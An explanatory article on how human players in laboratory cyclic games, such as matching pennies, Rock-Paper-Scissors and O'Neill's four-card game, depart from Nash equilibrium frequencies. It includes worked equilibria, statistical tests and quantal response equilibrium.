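# Departures from Nash equilibrium frequencies in human cyclic-game experiments

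## Cyclic games and what Nash equilibrium predicts

In a cyclic game, best responses form a cycle, so no combination of fixed choices is stable. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors, so anyone who settles on one of them gives the opponent a reason to choose another. In Nash equilibrium, players randomise with probabilities determined by the payoffs. Experimenters have paid people to play cyclic games, sometimes once and sometimes for thousands of rounds, and compared their choices with those probabilities. Average frequencies often differ from the prediction. In other experiments the averages are close to the prediction, but players' choices keep cycling around them.

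Whether a departure is statistically detectable depends on the length of the experiment as well as the size of the departure, so detectability and size are separate questions. A long enough experiment can detect a departure of one percentage point, which may have little effect on anyone's payoff, while a short one can miss a departure of ten points.

### Best responses and mixed strategies

In matching pennies, the smallest cyclic game, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player, Row, wins if the coins match, and the other, Column, wins if they differ. A best response is the strategy that has the highest payoff against what the other players are doing. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) describe how best responses cycle in this game in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*. If Row expects Heads, Row plays Heads. Column's best response is Tails, so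 Row switches to Tails, Column switches back to Heads, and the cycle repeats. Two players with two choices each can rank their payoffs in 16 ways (leaving ties aside), and two of these produce such a cycle. Games with more choices can have longer cycles. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) study large games with random payoffs in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. In these games, two players who take turns playing best responses also end up repeating one sequence of actions.

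A mixed strategy is a rule that picks each available strategy with a set probability. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses such rules to define an equilibrium as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to show that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. In a cyclic game, the equilibrium has to involve mixing, because at least one player would gain by switching from any combination of fixed choices.

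### An equilibrium worked by hand

Suppose Row earns 9 if both players choose Heads, 1 if both choose Tails, and nothing otherwise, while Column earns 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Each cell below lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Write *q* for the probability that Column plays Heads. Row then earns 9*q* on average from Heads and 1 − *q* from Tails. If either number were larger, Row would make that choice every time, Column would answer it every time, and the circle would start again. Row is content to mix only if the two are equal:

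9*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/10.

If Row plays Heads with probability *p*, Column earns 1 − *p* on average from playing Heads, which wins when Row plays Tails, and *p* from playing Tails. These are equal when *p* = 1/2. In equilibrium, Row plays Heads half the time and Column plays Heads one time in ten. Row earns an average of 0.9 a round and Column earns 0.5.

This looks backwards to most people who meet it for the first time. The large prize belongs to Row, and yet it is Column's behaviour that it changes. Raise the 9 to 99 and Column's share of Heads falls to one in a hundred, while Row still plays Heads exactly half the time. The algebra shows why. Each player's mix has to leave the *opponent* indifferent between the opponent's own choices, so it depends only on the opponent's payoffs. (Quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better strategies more often but make errors and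 expect others to do the same, drops this feature.)

Indifference also makes the prediction rather fragile. As long as Column plays Heads one time in ten, Row earns 0.9 from any mix of Heads and Tails, including always playing one of them, so Row has no direct incentive to play Heads half the time. Row loses by departing from one half only if Column notices and responds. If Row drifts to 70% Heads, for example, Column can switch to always playing Tails, which raises Column's earnings from 0.5 to 0.7 and cuts Row's from 0.9 to 0.3. Small departures also give Column little to notice. Against a Row who plays 55% Heads, perfect play raises Column's earnings only from 0.50 to 0.55.

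### Three separate predictions

Experimenters test equilibrium play in at least three ways, and a set of data can pass one test and fail another.

The most common test compares the time average, which is the share of all choices that went to each strategy over a session or period, with the equilibrium probabilities. A stricter test checks whether a player's next choice is independent of both players' earlier choices, as it is in equilibrium. Researchers can also test whether each subject, and not just the pool of subjects, uses the equilibrium mix.

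*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) uses the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 to show that choices can have the right average without being independent. The average is one half, as in fair coin-tossing, but an opponent in matching pennies who had spotted the pattern would win every round. A standard test counts runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. A hundred independent choices, split evenly, contain about 51 runs on average, give or take 5, while a hundred alternating choices contain 100. Experimenters have distinguished averages from independence since *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (Brown and Rosenthal, 1990) found strong serial correlation in data whose averages had looked favourable to the theory. Gauriot, Page and Wooders summarise the laboratory record more harshly, saying that student subjects' choices depart from the equilibrium proportions and are not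 serially independent either.

Individual mixes can also depart from equilibrium without affecting the pooled average. If five of ten Row players always play Heads and the other five always play Tails, their pooled average is exactly 50%. This is bad play if each of them has a fixed partner, because the partner will learn to exploit the pattern. If they meet anonymous partners at random, however, a Column player can't tell which type of Row player they face, and is equally likely to meet Heads or Tails each time. The population mix, meaning the shares of the group playing each strategy at one moment, then matches the equilibrium, and no one gains by changing strategy, even though no Row player randomises. Individual departures from equilibrium are therefore stronger evidence against the theory when partners are fixed than when they are anonymous and randomly matched.

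### Why learning may approach the equilibrium or leave it

Nash's proof establishes that an equilibrium exists. It gives no reason to expect that people who start somewhere else will get there.

An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers playing some other mix always does worse than the incumbents. Suppose that in Rock-Paper-Scissors a loss pays 0, a tie 1 and a win *a*. By symmetry, the equilibrium is one third of each choice, whatever *a* is. Every choice earns the same on average against an incumbent playing this mix, so any difference in earnings comes from encounters with newcomers. Newcomers who always play Rock tie with each other and earn 1. An incumbent who meets one of them ties, wins and loses equally often, and so earns (1 + *a*)/3 on average, which is more than 1 only if *a* is greater than 2. The threshold is the same for any other kind of newcomer.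 Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, therefore treat games with *a* above 2 as stable and games with *a* below 2 as unstable.

The same threshold helps to explain how play changes over time. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues, 2015) describes evolutionary dynamics in which more successful strategies typically become more frequent. Suppose 40% of a group play Rock and 30% play each of the others. Paper earns the most whatever the value of *a*, so play starts to shift towards Paper, but whether Rock also becomes more common depends on *a*. If a win pays 4, Rock earns 1.60 against a group average of 1.66, so players move away from the overused choice and the cycles shrink. If a win pays 1.1, Rock earns 0.73 against an average of 0.70, so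 it becomes even more common and the cycles widen.

Whether play converges depends on how quickly players adjust, as well as on the payoffs. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. That average moves slowly, and in games like matching pennies it settles at the equilibrium. A player who responds only to the opponent's last choice keeps cycling forever. Pangallo and colleagues attribute the failure to converge to players who adapt too quickly to each other's moves. They also find that players who hardly respond to payoffs settle near the centroid, the point at which all strategies are equally common, which may be far from the equilibrium. In the worked example, Column would play Heads 50% of the time at the centroid, compared with 10% at the equilibrium. Slow averaging can also fail to produce convergence.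 In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a game resembling Rock-Paper-Scissors, with three choices for each player, in which fictitious play spirals outwards in ever longer cycles. Later theorists derived a prediction of average play for such cases, called the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP).

This makes correlated choices hard to interpret. Cason and colleagues list three possibilities: play may be moving away from equilibrium, it may be as close to equilibrium as learning will bring it, or it may still be approaching equilibrium when the session ends.

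### What happens in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues used a fairly typical design. Twelve students sat at networked computers for 80 rounds. In each round the computer paired them at random, and afterwards each student saw the partner's choice, the payoff, and how all twelve had chosen. At the end, dice rolls determined which 10 of the 80 rounds were paid in cash. The instructions never used the words "game" or "play", and the choices were labeled A to D, to keep students from bringing in habits from games they already knew.

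Experiments differ most in their matching protocol, the rule that decides whom a subject plays. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 card game, every subject faced the same opponent for all 105 rounds, which gave both a chance to study each other's habits. Random rematching largely removes that chance. Wang and colleagues rematched students within groups of six for 300 rounds and told them only about their own matches. Other experimenters have had each subject play against the whole group at once. The subject's payoff then depends on the whole group's mix of choices rather than on who their opponent happens to be, which makes the current best response much easier to see. In some experiments, subjects play only once. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran matching pennies this way with 50 subjects in five cohorts, an experiment that *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* re-examines.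 One-shot play rules out both learning from earlier rounds and testing whether choices are independent over time.

### How far chance alone would move the averages

Even people who played the equilibrium perfectly would not hit its frequencies exactly. If each of *n* independent choices goes to a strategy with probability *p*, the observed share has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and it lands within about two standard deviations of *p* in 95 cases out of 100. For one Row player who tosses a fair coin 100 times, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so anything from 40% to 60% Heads is unremarkable. For ten such players together it is 1.6 points, and a pooled share of 40% would be very strong evidence against equilibrium play.

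*Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, a 2013 paper, lists 1,800 choices from each of twelve groups. By chance alone, a group's share of Rock would vary around one third with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so nearly every group should fall between 31.1% and 35.6%. Seven of the twelve are above that range. Over all 21,600 choices, the share of Rock is 35.7%, about seven standard deviations too high. Choices that depend on one another can vary more than independent ones, so the figure is probably lower than seven. But the excess is still more than four standard errors when the standard error is estimated from the variation between groups, which doesn't require choices within a group to be independent.

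So the preference for Rock is real but tiny, at a little over two percentage points. If a win pays 2 and a tie 1, someone who played only Paper against this mix would earn about 1.035 a round, compared with 1 for equilibrium play.

Individual players depart further from equilibrium frequencies than group averages do. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each subject made 300 choices. If subjects had chosen at random with equal probabilities, the frequency of each action would have had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across subjects. The actual standard deviations across 354 subjects were 8 points for Rock, 7 for Paper and 6 for Scissors. Subjects tended to repeat their last choice, which explains some of the extra spread, but the repetition would have to be very strong to explain all of it. The averages over the same subjects were 36%, 33% and 32%, which Wang and colleagues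 reasonably describe as consistent with equilibrium, though that description fits individual subjects less well.

If 50 subjects all play the equilibrium and each is tested separately at the 5% level, two or three can be expected to fail. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, therefore compare the number of failures with the number that chance would produce. They also check whether the distribution of test results is what it would be if everyone randomised correctly.

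## O'Neill's card game and later zero-sum experiments

In O'Neill's game, each player holds an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and picks one without seeing the other's choice. The row player wins if both play the Joker or if they play different number cards (the Ace counts as a number card). Otherwise, the column player wins. The winner of each round gets five cents and the loser gets nothing. The table shows the winner for each combination.

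| | Column: Joker | Column: Ace | Column: Two | Column: Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Joker** | Row | Column | Column | Column |
| **Row: Ace** | Column | Column | Row | Row |
| **Row: Two** | Column | Row | Column | Row |
| **Row: Three** | Column | Row | Row | Column |

A Row player who always played the Joker would lose to any number card, and a Column player who always played the Ace would lose to a Two or a Three, so both have to mix. Suppose Column plays the Joker with probability *b* and the number cards equally often. Row's Joker then wins with probability *b*. Row's Ace wins when Column plays a Two or a Three, which has probability 2(1 − *b*)/3. Row is indifferent when

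*b* = 2(1 − *b*)/3, so *b* = 2/5.

The same reasoning applies to Row. If Row plays the Joker with probability *a*, Column's Joker wins with probability 1 − *a* and Column's Ace wins with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)/3. These are equal at *a* = 2/5. In equilibrium, each player plays the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and Row wins 40% of the rounds.

The game is zero-sum because one player's win is always the other's loss. In two-player zero-sum games, Nash equilibrium coincides with John von Neumann's older minimax solution, in which each player chooses the mix of moves with the highest average payoff against the opponent's most damaging response. Experimenters who study these games therefore usually call equilibrium play "minimax play".

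*Nonmetric Test of the Minimax Theory of Two-Person Zerosum Games* (O'Neill, 1987) used a game with only two possible outcomes, so the experimenter didn't need to know how subjects value money. In a game with prizes of 1 and 9, the equilibrium depends on how much more a player values the 9, which nobody can observe directly. In O'Neill's game, a card that wins with probability *p* is worth *p* × *u*(5 cents) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing), where *u* is the value the player puts on each outcome. This rises with *p* for anyone who prefers a nickel to nothing, so cautious players and gamblers both want the highest chance of winning and have the same equilibrium. Walker and Wooders point out that this also holds for the whole series of rounds.

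### Close averages

O'Neill had 25 pairs of subjects play 105 rounds each, always against the same partner, with $5.25 at stake per pair. In the subject-by-subject results that Walker and Wooders print, Row players chose the Joker an average of 36.2% of the time and Column players 42.6%. The number cards averaged 21.3% each for Row and 19.1% each for Column. Subjects chose the Ace more often than the other two number cards. Okano (2008) later tried to avoid this bias in *Minimax Play by Teams* by replacing the cards with colours. Row won 41.0% of the rounds in O'Neill's experiment.

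O'Neill read this as support for the theory, and the averages are close to its predictions. If subjects had treated all four cards alike, they would have played the Joker 25% of the time. Fourteen years later, Walker and Wooders still considered play in O'Neill's experiment the closest to a mixed equilibrium.

The departures are small but statistically detectable. Over 2,625 rounds, chance alone would give each side's share of Jokers a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Row's share is about four standard deviations below equilibrium, and Column's is nearly three above it. A player who always played the Joker against the average Row player would win 63.8% of rounds instead of 60%, if Row never adjusted. That would earn about four extra nickels over 105 rounds.

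Row's win rate looks like the most impressive of O'Neill's numbers, but it is a rather weak test. If both players divide their number cards evenly and choose independently of each other, Row wins with probability

0.4 + (5/3)(*a* − 0.4)(*b* − 0.4).

The change in Row's win rate depends on the product of the two players' departures from playing the Joker 40% of the time, so it is small unless both departures are large, and zero if either player is at 40%. If both players used all four cards equally often, each would play the Joker 15 percentage points too rarely, and Row would still win 43.75% of the rounds.

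### Brown and Rosenthal's re-analysis

Brown and Rosenthal reanalyzed O'Neill's data in 1990 and found less support for equilibrium play than he had. The departures appeared in the play of individual subjects, whose shares of Jokers ranged from 16% to 72%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. If everyone had played the equilibrium mix, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

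Brown and Rosenthal tested subjects' own mixes directly and rejected equilibrium play about as often as Walker and Wooders later did with a different test on the same data. Walker and Wooders compared how often each subject won with the Joker and with the number cards. Both should win equally often if the partner plays the Joker 40% of the time, whatever else has happened. The difference was significant at the 5% level for 10 of the 50 subjects, when chance would produce two or three. Those ten belong to nine of the 25 pairs. With only 105 rounds, a subject's two win rates have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant, so these are large departures from equilibrium, and the test may well have missed smaller ones.

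A pair's average win rate can be close to equilibrium even when the players' choices are not. In one pair, Column played the Joker in 76 of the 105 rounds. Row won 29 of the 35 rounds in which Row played the Joker, but only 15 of the 70 in which Row played a number card. Against the same choices by Column, Row would have won 76 rounds by always playing the Joker. Row actually won 44, or 42%, which is close to the equilibrium rate.

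Brown and Rosenthal found serial correlation in the players' choices, and several players' choices depended significantly on their opponent's earlier cards. If an opponent mixes as the theory requires, earlier cards don't help predict the next one, so there is no reason to respond to them. Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the players themselves did not believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium. They saw no sign that subjects came closer to equilibrium play with experience.

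Serial correlation does have a more innocent explanation, which is that people are bad at producing random sequences. Psychologists have found that people who try to do so usually switch too often. A subject might intend to play the Joker 40% of the time, independently each round, and simply fail to carry it out. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, tested this by eliciting the mixed strategies themselves from people playing O'Neill's game. The mixes that subjects intended to play weren't the equilibrium mix either. Clumsy randomising is therefore at most part of the explanation. (Other experimenters have put a computer on one side of such games to control what the human faces, and Wang and Yao (2021), in *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, look for cycles in data from O'Neill's game.)

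O'Neill replied in the same journal with *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination* (1991). He recalled that non-cooperative game theory had found so little support by the mid-1960s that laboratory tests of it nearly stopped. Compared with that record, averages within four points of the prediction were encouraging. The comparison is a reason to consider the size of a departure as well as its statistical significance, but it doesn't explain the spread between subjects or their response to each other's past cards.

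### How the same results can count for and against the theory

*Does Minimax Work?* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx, 2001) reports experimental support for von Neumann's theory in two-person zero-sum games. But Okano cites the same experiment as one of several in which subjects' choice frequencies vary substantially more than the theory predicts, and other writers list it among those in which people do not play near the equilibrium.

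Both descriptions can be right because they concern different questions. Comparing pooled averages with the prediction shows whether the theory gives roughly the right frequencies, while testing each subject separately shows whether people play the equilibrium. Because O'Neill's partners were fixed, testing each subject is the better check on the theory. Pooled averages are enough for forecasting how often a crowd of players will choose the Joker.

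Whether a test rejects equilibrium also depends on the amount of data. When Walker and Wooders applied their win-rate test to the serves of professional tennis players, it rejected equilibrium in only one of 40 cases, compared with 10 of 50 for O'Neill's subjects. In their numerical example, the receiver should guess "left" two-thirds of the time. If every receiver guessed left only half the time, the joint test on all 40 cases would reject equilibrium with probability 0.58, so it would miss this 17-point departure 42% of the time. The tennis players do seem closer to equilibrium than O'Neill's subjects, but passing this test doesn't rule out departures larger than those in O'Neill's averages.

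In some zero-sum games, even pooled behaviour departs from equilibrium. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) found substantial divergences in constant-sum games with four and six choices per player. These games are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games because the payoffs always add up to the same total. A learning model in which players favour the choices with the best average payoff so far explained play over time better than one in which they respond to their beliefs about the opponent. The closeness of O'Neill's averages to equilibrium may therefore be partly due to his particular game.

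### Teams and individuals

Okano repeated O'Neill's game at the University of Tokyo in 2006 to see whether two people who can talk to each other play it better than one. Thirty-six students played alone against other individuals, and 38 teams of two students played against other teams, discussing each choice face to face. Each individual or team faced the same anonymous opponent throughout, seated in another room. The screen gave the winning rules in words and listed every earlier round. A win paid 50 yen per person, about 43 cents, in both conditions.

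Okano's study, published in 2013, had 150 paid rounds, but he used only the first 132 from every session because a computer failure in round 133 of one session confused the subjects. He also dropped one pair of teams because a member left partway through. Each condition then had 18 pairs.

| | O'Neill, individuals | Okano, individuals | Okano, teams | Equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's share of Jokers | 36.2% | 40.6% | 41.9% | 40% |
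| Column's share of Jokers | 42.6% | 42.5% | 42.4% | 40% |
| Row's win rate | 41.0% | 39.2% | 40.9% | 40% |
| Standard deviation of Joker shares across players or teams | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 5.3 points | 4.8 points over 105 rounds, 4.3 over 132 |
| Unequal win rates at the 5% level | 10 of 50 | 8 of 36 | 3 of 36 | about 1 in 20 |

Individuals' pooled frequencies fit the equilibrium prediction slightly better than teams' did. Okano tested how often each of the 16 combinations of choices came up, and got a *p*-value of 0.38 for individuals and 0.06 for teams. (A *p*-value is the probability of data at least this far from the prediction if everyone were playing the equilibrium.) From these two numbers alone, one would conclude that talking had not helped.

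The order reverses when each player or team is tested separately. Eight of the 36 individuals had frequencies that differed from the equilibrium mix at the 5% level, compared with three of the 36 teams. Chance would produce about two in each group. These counts alone are weak evidence of a difference between the two conditions, because a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five if teams and individuals were equally likely to fail the test. Okano's joint tests use more of the information by adding up how far everyone was from the prediction, and they give *p*-values of 0.27 for teams and 0.0004 for individuals.

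Teams were no better than individuals at randomizing. Serial correlation was significant for five teams and three individuals, and nearly all of them repeated choices too often, whereas people usually alternate too much. Okano notes that earlier experimenters suggested anonymous play through a computer may encourage repetition, while turning over cards in front of an opponent, as O'Neill's subjects did, may encourage switching.

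Two habits seem to account for the unequal win rates among the individuals. In some pairs, a round with two Jokers tended to lead to another, so Column kept losing with the same card. Okano's explanation is that the Joker feels strong to Column because it beats three of Row's four cards, so Column tries it again after losing, and Row anticipates this. This is plausible, though the experiment recorded only choices, not beliefs. The other habit is playing all four colours about equally often, which four individuals did, three of them as Row. Row's Joker may look weak because it beats only one card. If Row plays the colours equally and Column notices, Column can play the Joker and win 75% of the time instead of 60%.

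These habits lasted through the 132 rounds. Okano (2014), in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, compared each player's use of the Joker in the first and second halves. The rank correlation among individuals was 0.71, so people who overplayed the Joker early mostly continued to. Among teams it was 0.11, and equilibrium play would have produced a correlation close to zero. The extra spread among individuals therefore comes largely from stable differences between people.

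Okano ran this analysis because of a dispute about professional footballers. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had reported in 2008 that footballers who played O'Neill's game in a laboratory conformed closely to equilibrium, while students did not. Wooders re-examined their data in 2010 and found that many of the footballers' frequencies were closer to the predicted ones than random play would typically produce. Footballers who overplayed a card in the first half also tended to underplay it in the second. The teams in Tokyo showed neither pattern.

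It is still unclear why a second person helps. Okano suggests that two people are better at spotting a habit that is losing them money, which is consistent with psychological studies where groups outperform individuals on problems with a demonstrably correct answer. He later had teams play against individuals, and had subjects play a different hide-and-seek game, but according to his 2014 paper the results did not establish the cause.

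### A thousand rounds of three-card poker

Perhaps 105 or 132 rounds are too few for players to learn. Individuals in the Tokyo data showed no sign of improvement, with three of the 36 failing the test in the first half and four in the second, but each half lasted only 66 rounds. In *Pulse in collapse*, Wang and Wang (2023) had 72 students at Zhejiang University play a simplified poker game in fixed pairs for 1,000 rounds.

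The deck has three cards, and each player chooses among eight strategies. Twelve pairs played each of three versions, which had different stakes. Most of the strategies are weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy does at least as well whatever the opponent does. Removing these, and then any that become dominated as a result, leaves very different games.

In the first version, two strategies survive for each player. Their best responses form a cycle as in matching pennies, and in equilibrium each player uses one strategy two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. In the second version, only one strategy survives for each player. That pair is stable, so the game isn't cyclic and provides little evidence about mixing. In the third version, three strategies survive for one player and two for the other, and Wang and Wang expected only weak cycling.

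Over 1,000 rounds, play moved closer to equilibrium in all three versions but did not reach it. In the last rounds, the observed frequencies were still closer to the predictions of logit dynamics than to the equilibrium. Logit dynamics is a noisy learning model in which players drift towards the strategies that currently pay better but sometimes choose worse ones.

It is unclear how much the model's success means. The model has two adjustable parameters, one for how sharply players respond to payoffs and one for how fast they adjust. Wang and Wang scanned a range of combinations and chose values that brought the model's frequencies close to the equilibrium. They did not fit the parameters to the subjects' choices, which makes the comparison fairer. But the model still has an advantage because it allows for noise, whereas the equilibrium puts no weight on most of the eight strategies, so every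 stray choice of one of them counts against it. A few leftover mistakes could produce the better fit even if players had otherwise stopped learning.

The subjects also had a harder task than O'Neill's, since they never saw the payoff matrix. They saw only the strategy labels, their opponent's choices and their own earnings, and had to work out the rest from experience. Some of the movement towards equilibrium must therefore come from subjects learning what the game was. They also played quickly, since sessions of about two hours allowed roughly seven seconds a round.

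The poker experiment also paid subjects differently. Part of their pay depended on how their total score ranked against others in the same role, so an extra point was worth a lot to someone about to overtake a rival and nothing to someone far from the next rank. A player who is behind near the end may then prefer a risky strategy to one with a better average score. O'Neill's two-outcome design rules out this complication, but the poker experiment's design does not.

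## Matching pennies with unequal payoffs

O'Neill's game has only two prizes, so it could not test an odd implication of mixed equilibrium, that a player's own payoffs do not affect that player's mix. In the 9-to-1 game worked earlier, for example, Row should play Heads half the time however large the Heads prize is. But when one of their payoffs rises, people more often choose the strategy that can earn it. Economists call this the own-payoff effect, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, describe it as the most common departure from equilibrium in games of this kind.

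### Changing one prize

Jack Ochs ran the first experiment of this type, published in 1995, with a Heads prize of 1, 4 or 9 for Row. Sixteen people played at each prize level. They kept the same role and met random opponents for 56 to 64 rounds, choosing a mix of moves each round instead of a single move. Ochs paid them in lottery tickets for a cash prize, which in theory removes the influence of risk attitudes.

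McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, varied more of the payoffs. Each group of 12 students at Caltech played two of four games. In game A, which is the 9-to-1 game in units of ten, Row earns 90 for matching on Heads and 10 for matching on Tails, while Column earns 10 for a mismatch. The other games change game A's payoffs. Game B multiplies Column's payoffs by four, game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four, and game D lowers Row's 90 to 40.

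In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play matching pennies once, with 25 in each role. The winner received 80 cents and the loser 40. In two other versions, they changed only Row's payoff for matching on Heads, to 320 cents in one and 44 cents in the other.

| | Row's Heads, equilibrium | Row's Heads, observed | Column's Heads, equilibrium | Column's Heads, observed |
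|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single play, prize 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| Single play, prize 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Single play, prize 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| Ochs, prize 4 | 50% | 54% | 20% | 34% |
| Ochs, prize 9 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 26% |
| Game D | 50% | 55% | 20% | 33% |
| Game A | 50% | 64% | 10% | 23% |
| Game B | 50% | 63% | 10% | 24% |
| Game C | 50% | 59% | 10% | 26% |

In a single play of the game, 24 of the 25 Row players chose Heads when it could pay 320 cents, although equilibrium predicts that only half would. If each had tossed a fair coin, the chance of at least 24 Heads would be less than one in a million. Column players were close to equilibrium, with four choosing Heads when the theory predicts about three.

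Row's departures are smaller in the repeated games, at 4 to 14 percentage points, but still easy to detect. In game A, Row's share of Heads ranged only from 61% to 68% across six groups, so the average is about eleven standard errors above one half. Experience may explain the smaller departures, but the payoffs and subjects also differed, so the comparison is only rough.

Row players responded sensibly to how Column played. In the 320-cent game, Heads earned Row an average of 85 cents and Tails 74. In the 44-cent game, Heads earned 43 cents and Tails 48, and nearly all Row players chose Tails. In game A, Column chose Heads 23% of the time, so Row's Heads was worth about 20 a round and Tails less than 8. Row could have earned more by moving even further from the equilibrium mix. Part of the puzzle is therefore why Column plays Heads too often in every repeated game, although Tails pays Column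 more.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as an explanation in 1995. In QRE, players make mistakes and expect others to make them too, but they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. The most common version is the logit form, in which the probability of a strategy is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ × its expected payoff. The precision λ controls how sharply players respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose every strategy with equal probability, and as λ grows without limit, play approaches the Nash equilibrium.

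In the 9-to-1 game, *p* is again Row's probability of Heads and *q* is Column's. Putting Row's average payoffs, 9*q* and 1 − *q*, into the formula gives

*p* = exp(9λ*q*) / [exp(9λ*q*) + exp(λ(1 − *q*))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(10*q* − 1))].

Column's payoffs, 1 − *p* from Heads and *p* from Tails, give

*q* = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2*p*))].

Both equations must hold at once. They have no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve them numerically for any λ.

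| Precision λ | Row's share of Heads | Column's share of Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| No limit (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

Adding mistakes raises Row's share of Heads from 50% to 89% because it changes how Column plays. If both players start at the Nash mix with λ = 1, Row plays Heads half the time, so Column's two choices have equal expected payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, Column can still play Heads 10% of the time, but a logit player chooses between equal payoffs with equal probability, so Column moves to 50% Heads. Heads is then worth 4.5 to Row and Tails only 0.5, and Row's share of Heads jumps to 98%. Column's Tails now wins nearly every time, so Column cuts Heads to 28%. Row then drops to 85%, Column rises slightly, and after a few more corrections they settle at 89% and 31%.

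The shift is in the same direction at any positive, finite λ. Column plays Heads less than half the time only if Heads pays Column less than Tails, which requires Row to play Heads more than half the time. Row does so only if Heads pays Row more than Tails, which requires Column to play Heads more than 10% of the time. Both players' shares of Heads are therefore above their Nash values, as they were in Ochs's data and in game A.

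Raising the prize makes Heads more attractive to Row at every *q*. With λ = 1, Row plays Heads 50% of the time for a prize of 1, 72% for a prize of 4 and 89% for a prize of 9, so the model produces an own-payoff effect.

Quantal response equilibrium overstates the own-payoff effect. In game A, a precision of about 1.6, with payoffs counted in tens, matches Column's share of Heads but predicts 88% Heads for Row, compared with the 64% observed. Goeree and colleagues report the same problem with Ochs's data and suggest that risk aversion explains it, since a cautious player values a large prize at less than its face value.

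Game C multiplies every payoff in game A by four. In the logit model this has the same effect as multiplying λ by four, because only the product of λ and the payoffs matters. At the λ that fits Column's play in game A, the model predicts that Row's share of Heads will fall from 88% in game A to 66% in game C, and Column's from 23% to 11%. In the experiment, Row's share fell by five percentage points and Column's rose by three. McKelvey and colleagues concluded that their data gave little support to the logit model's predictions about the size of payoffs. A version in which λ differs between people fitted significantly better, though it is also more flexible.

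### Twelve games in Bonn

Most of these comparisons cover only QRE and Nash equilibrium. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) tested five theories, including these two, on twelve games with 864 students at the University of Bonn.

Each student played one game for 200 rounds. Groups consisted of four Row players and four Column players, who kept their roles and were matched at random within the group. After each round, players saw the opponent's choice and payoff. A point was worth 1.6 euro cents, and students earned about €24 on average. Twelve groups played each of the six constant-sum games, and six groups played each of the six non-constant-sum games. The 108 groups had no contact with one another, so each counts as an independent observation.

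In game 1, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Row: Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Best responses also form a cycle in this game. Row's best response to Left is Up, Column's best response to Up is Right, Row's best response to Right is Down, and Column's best response to Down is Left. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 1/11 and Column plays Left with probability 10/11.

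Selten and Chmura considered three alternatives to Nash equilibrium and QRE. Each is based on a rule of thumb that people might follow, and predicts a pair of shares that would persist if everyone followed it.

**Action-sampling equilibrium.** A player recalls seven of the other side's past choices and plays the best response to that sample. Suppose Row recalls six Lefts and one Right. Up would have earned 60 points against this sample and Down 64. Up is therefore the better choice only if all seven were Left, which happens with probability *q*⁷, where *q* is now Column's share of Left. Column, similarly, plays Left only after a sample of seven Downs. If *p* is Row's share of Up, then

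*p* = *q*⁷ and *q* = (1 − *p*)⁷,

which gives *p* = 0.057 and *q* = 0.664.

The sample size of seven came from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items. Selten and Chmura call this reasoning weak, but seven also fitted their data better than any other size from two to ten. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games* (Selten and Chmura 2005), an earlier version of the study, shows why the rule produces an own-payoff effect. If Row's payoff from Up against Left rises from 10 to 12, six Lefts out of seven are enough to make Up the better choice, so Row plays it more often. A rise to 10.5 changes nothing, because Row must still recall seven Lefts for Up to be better.

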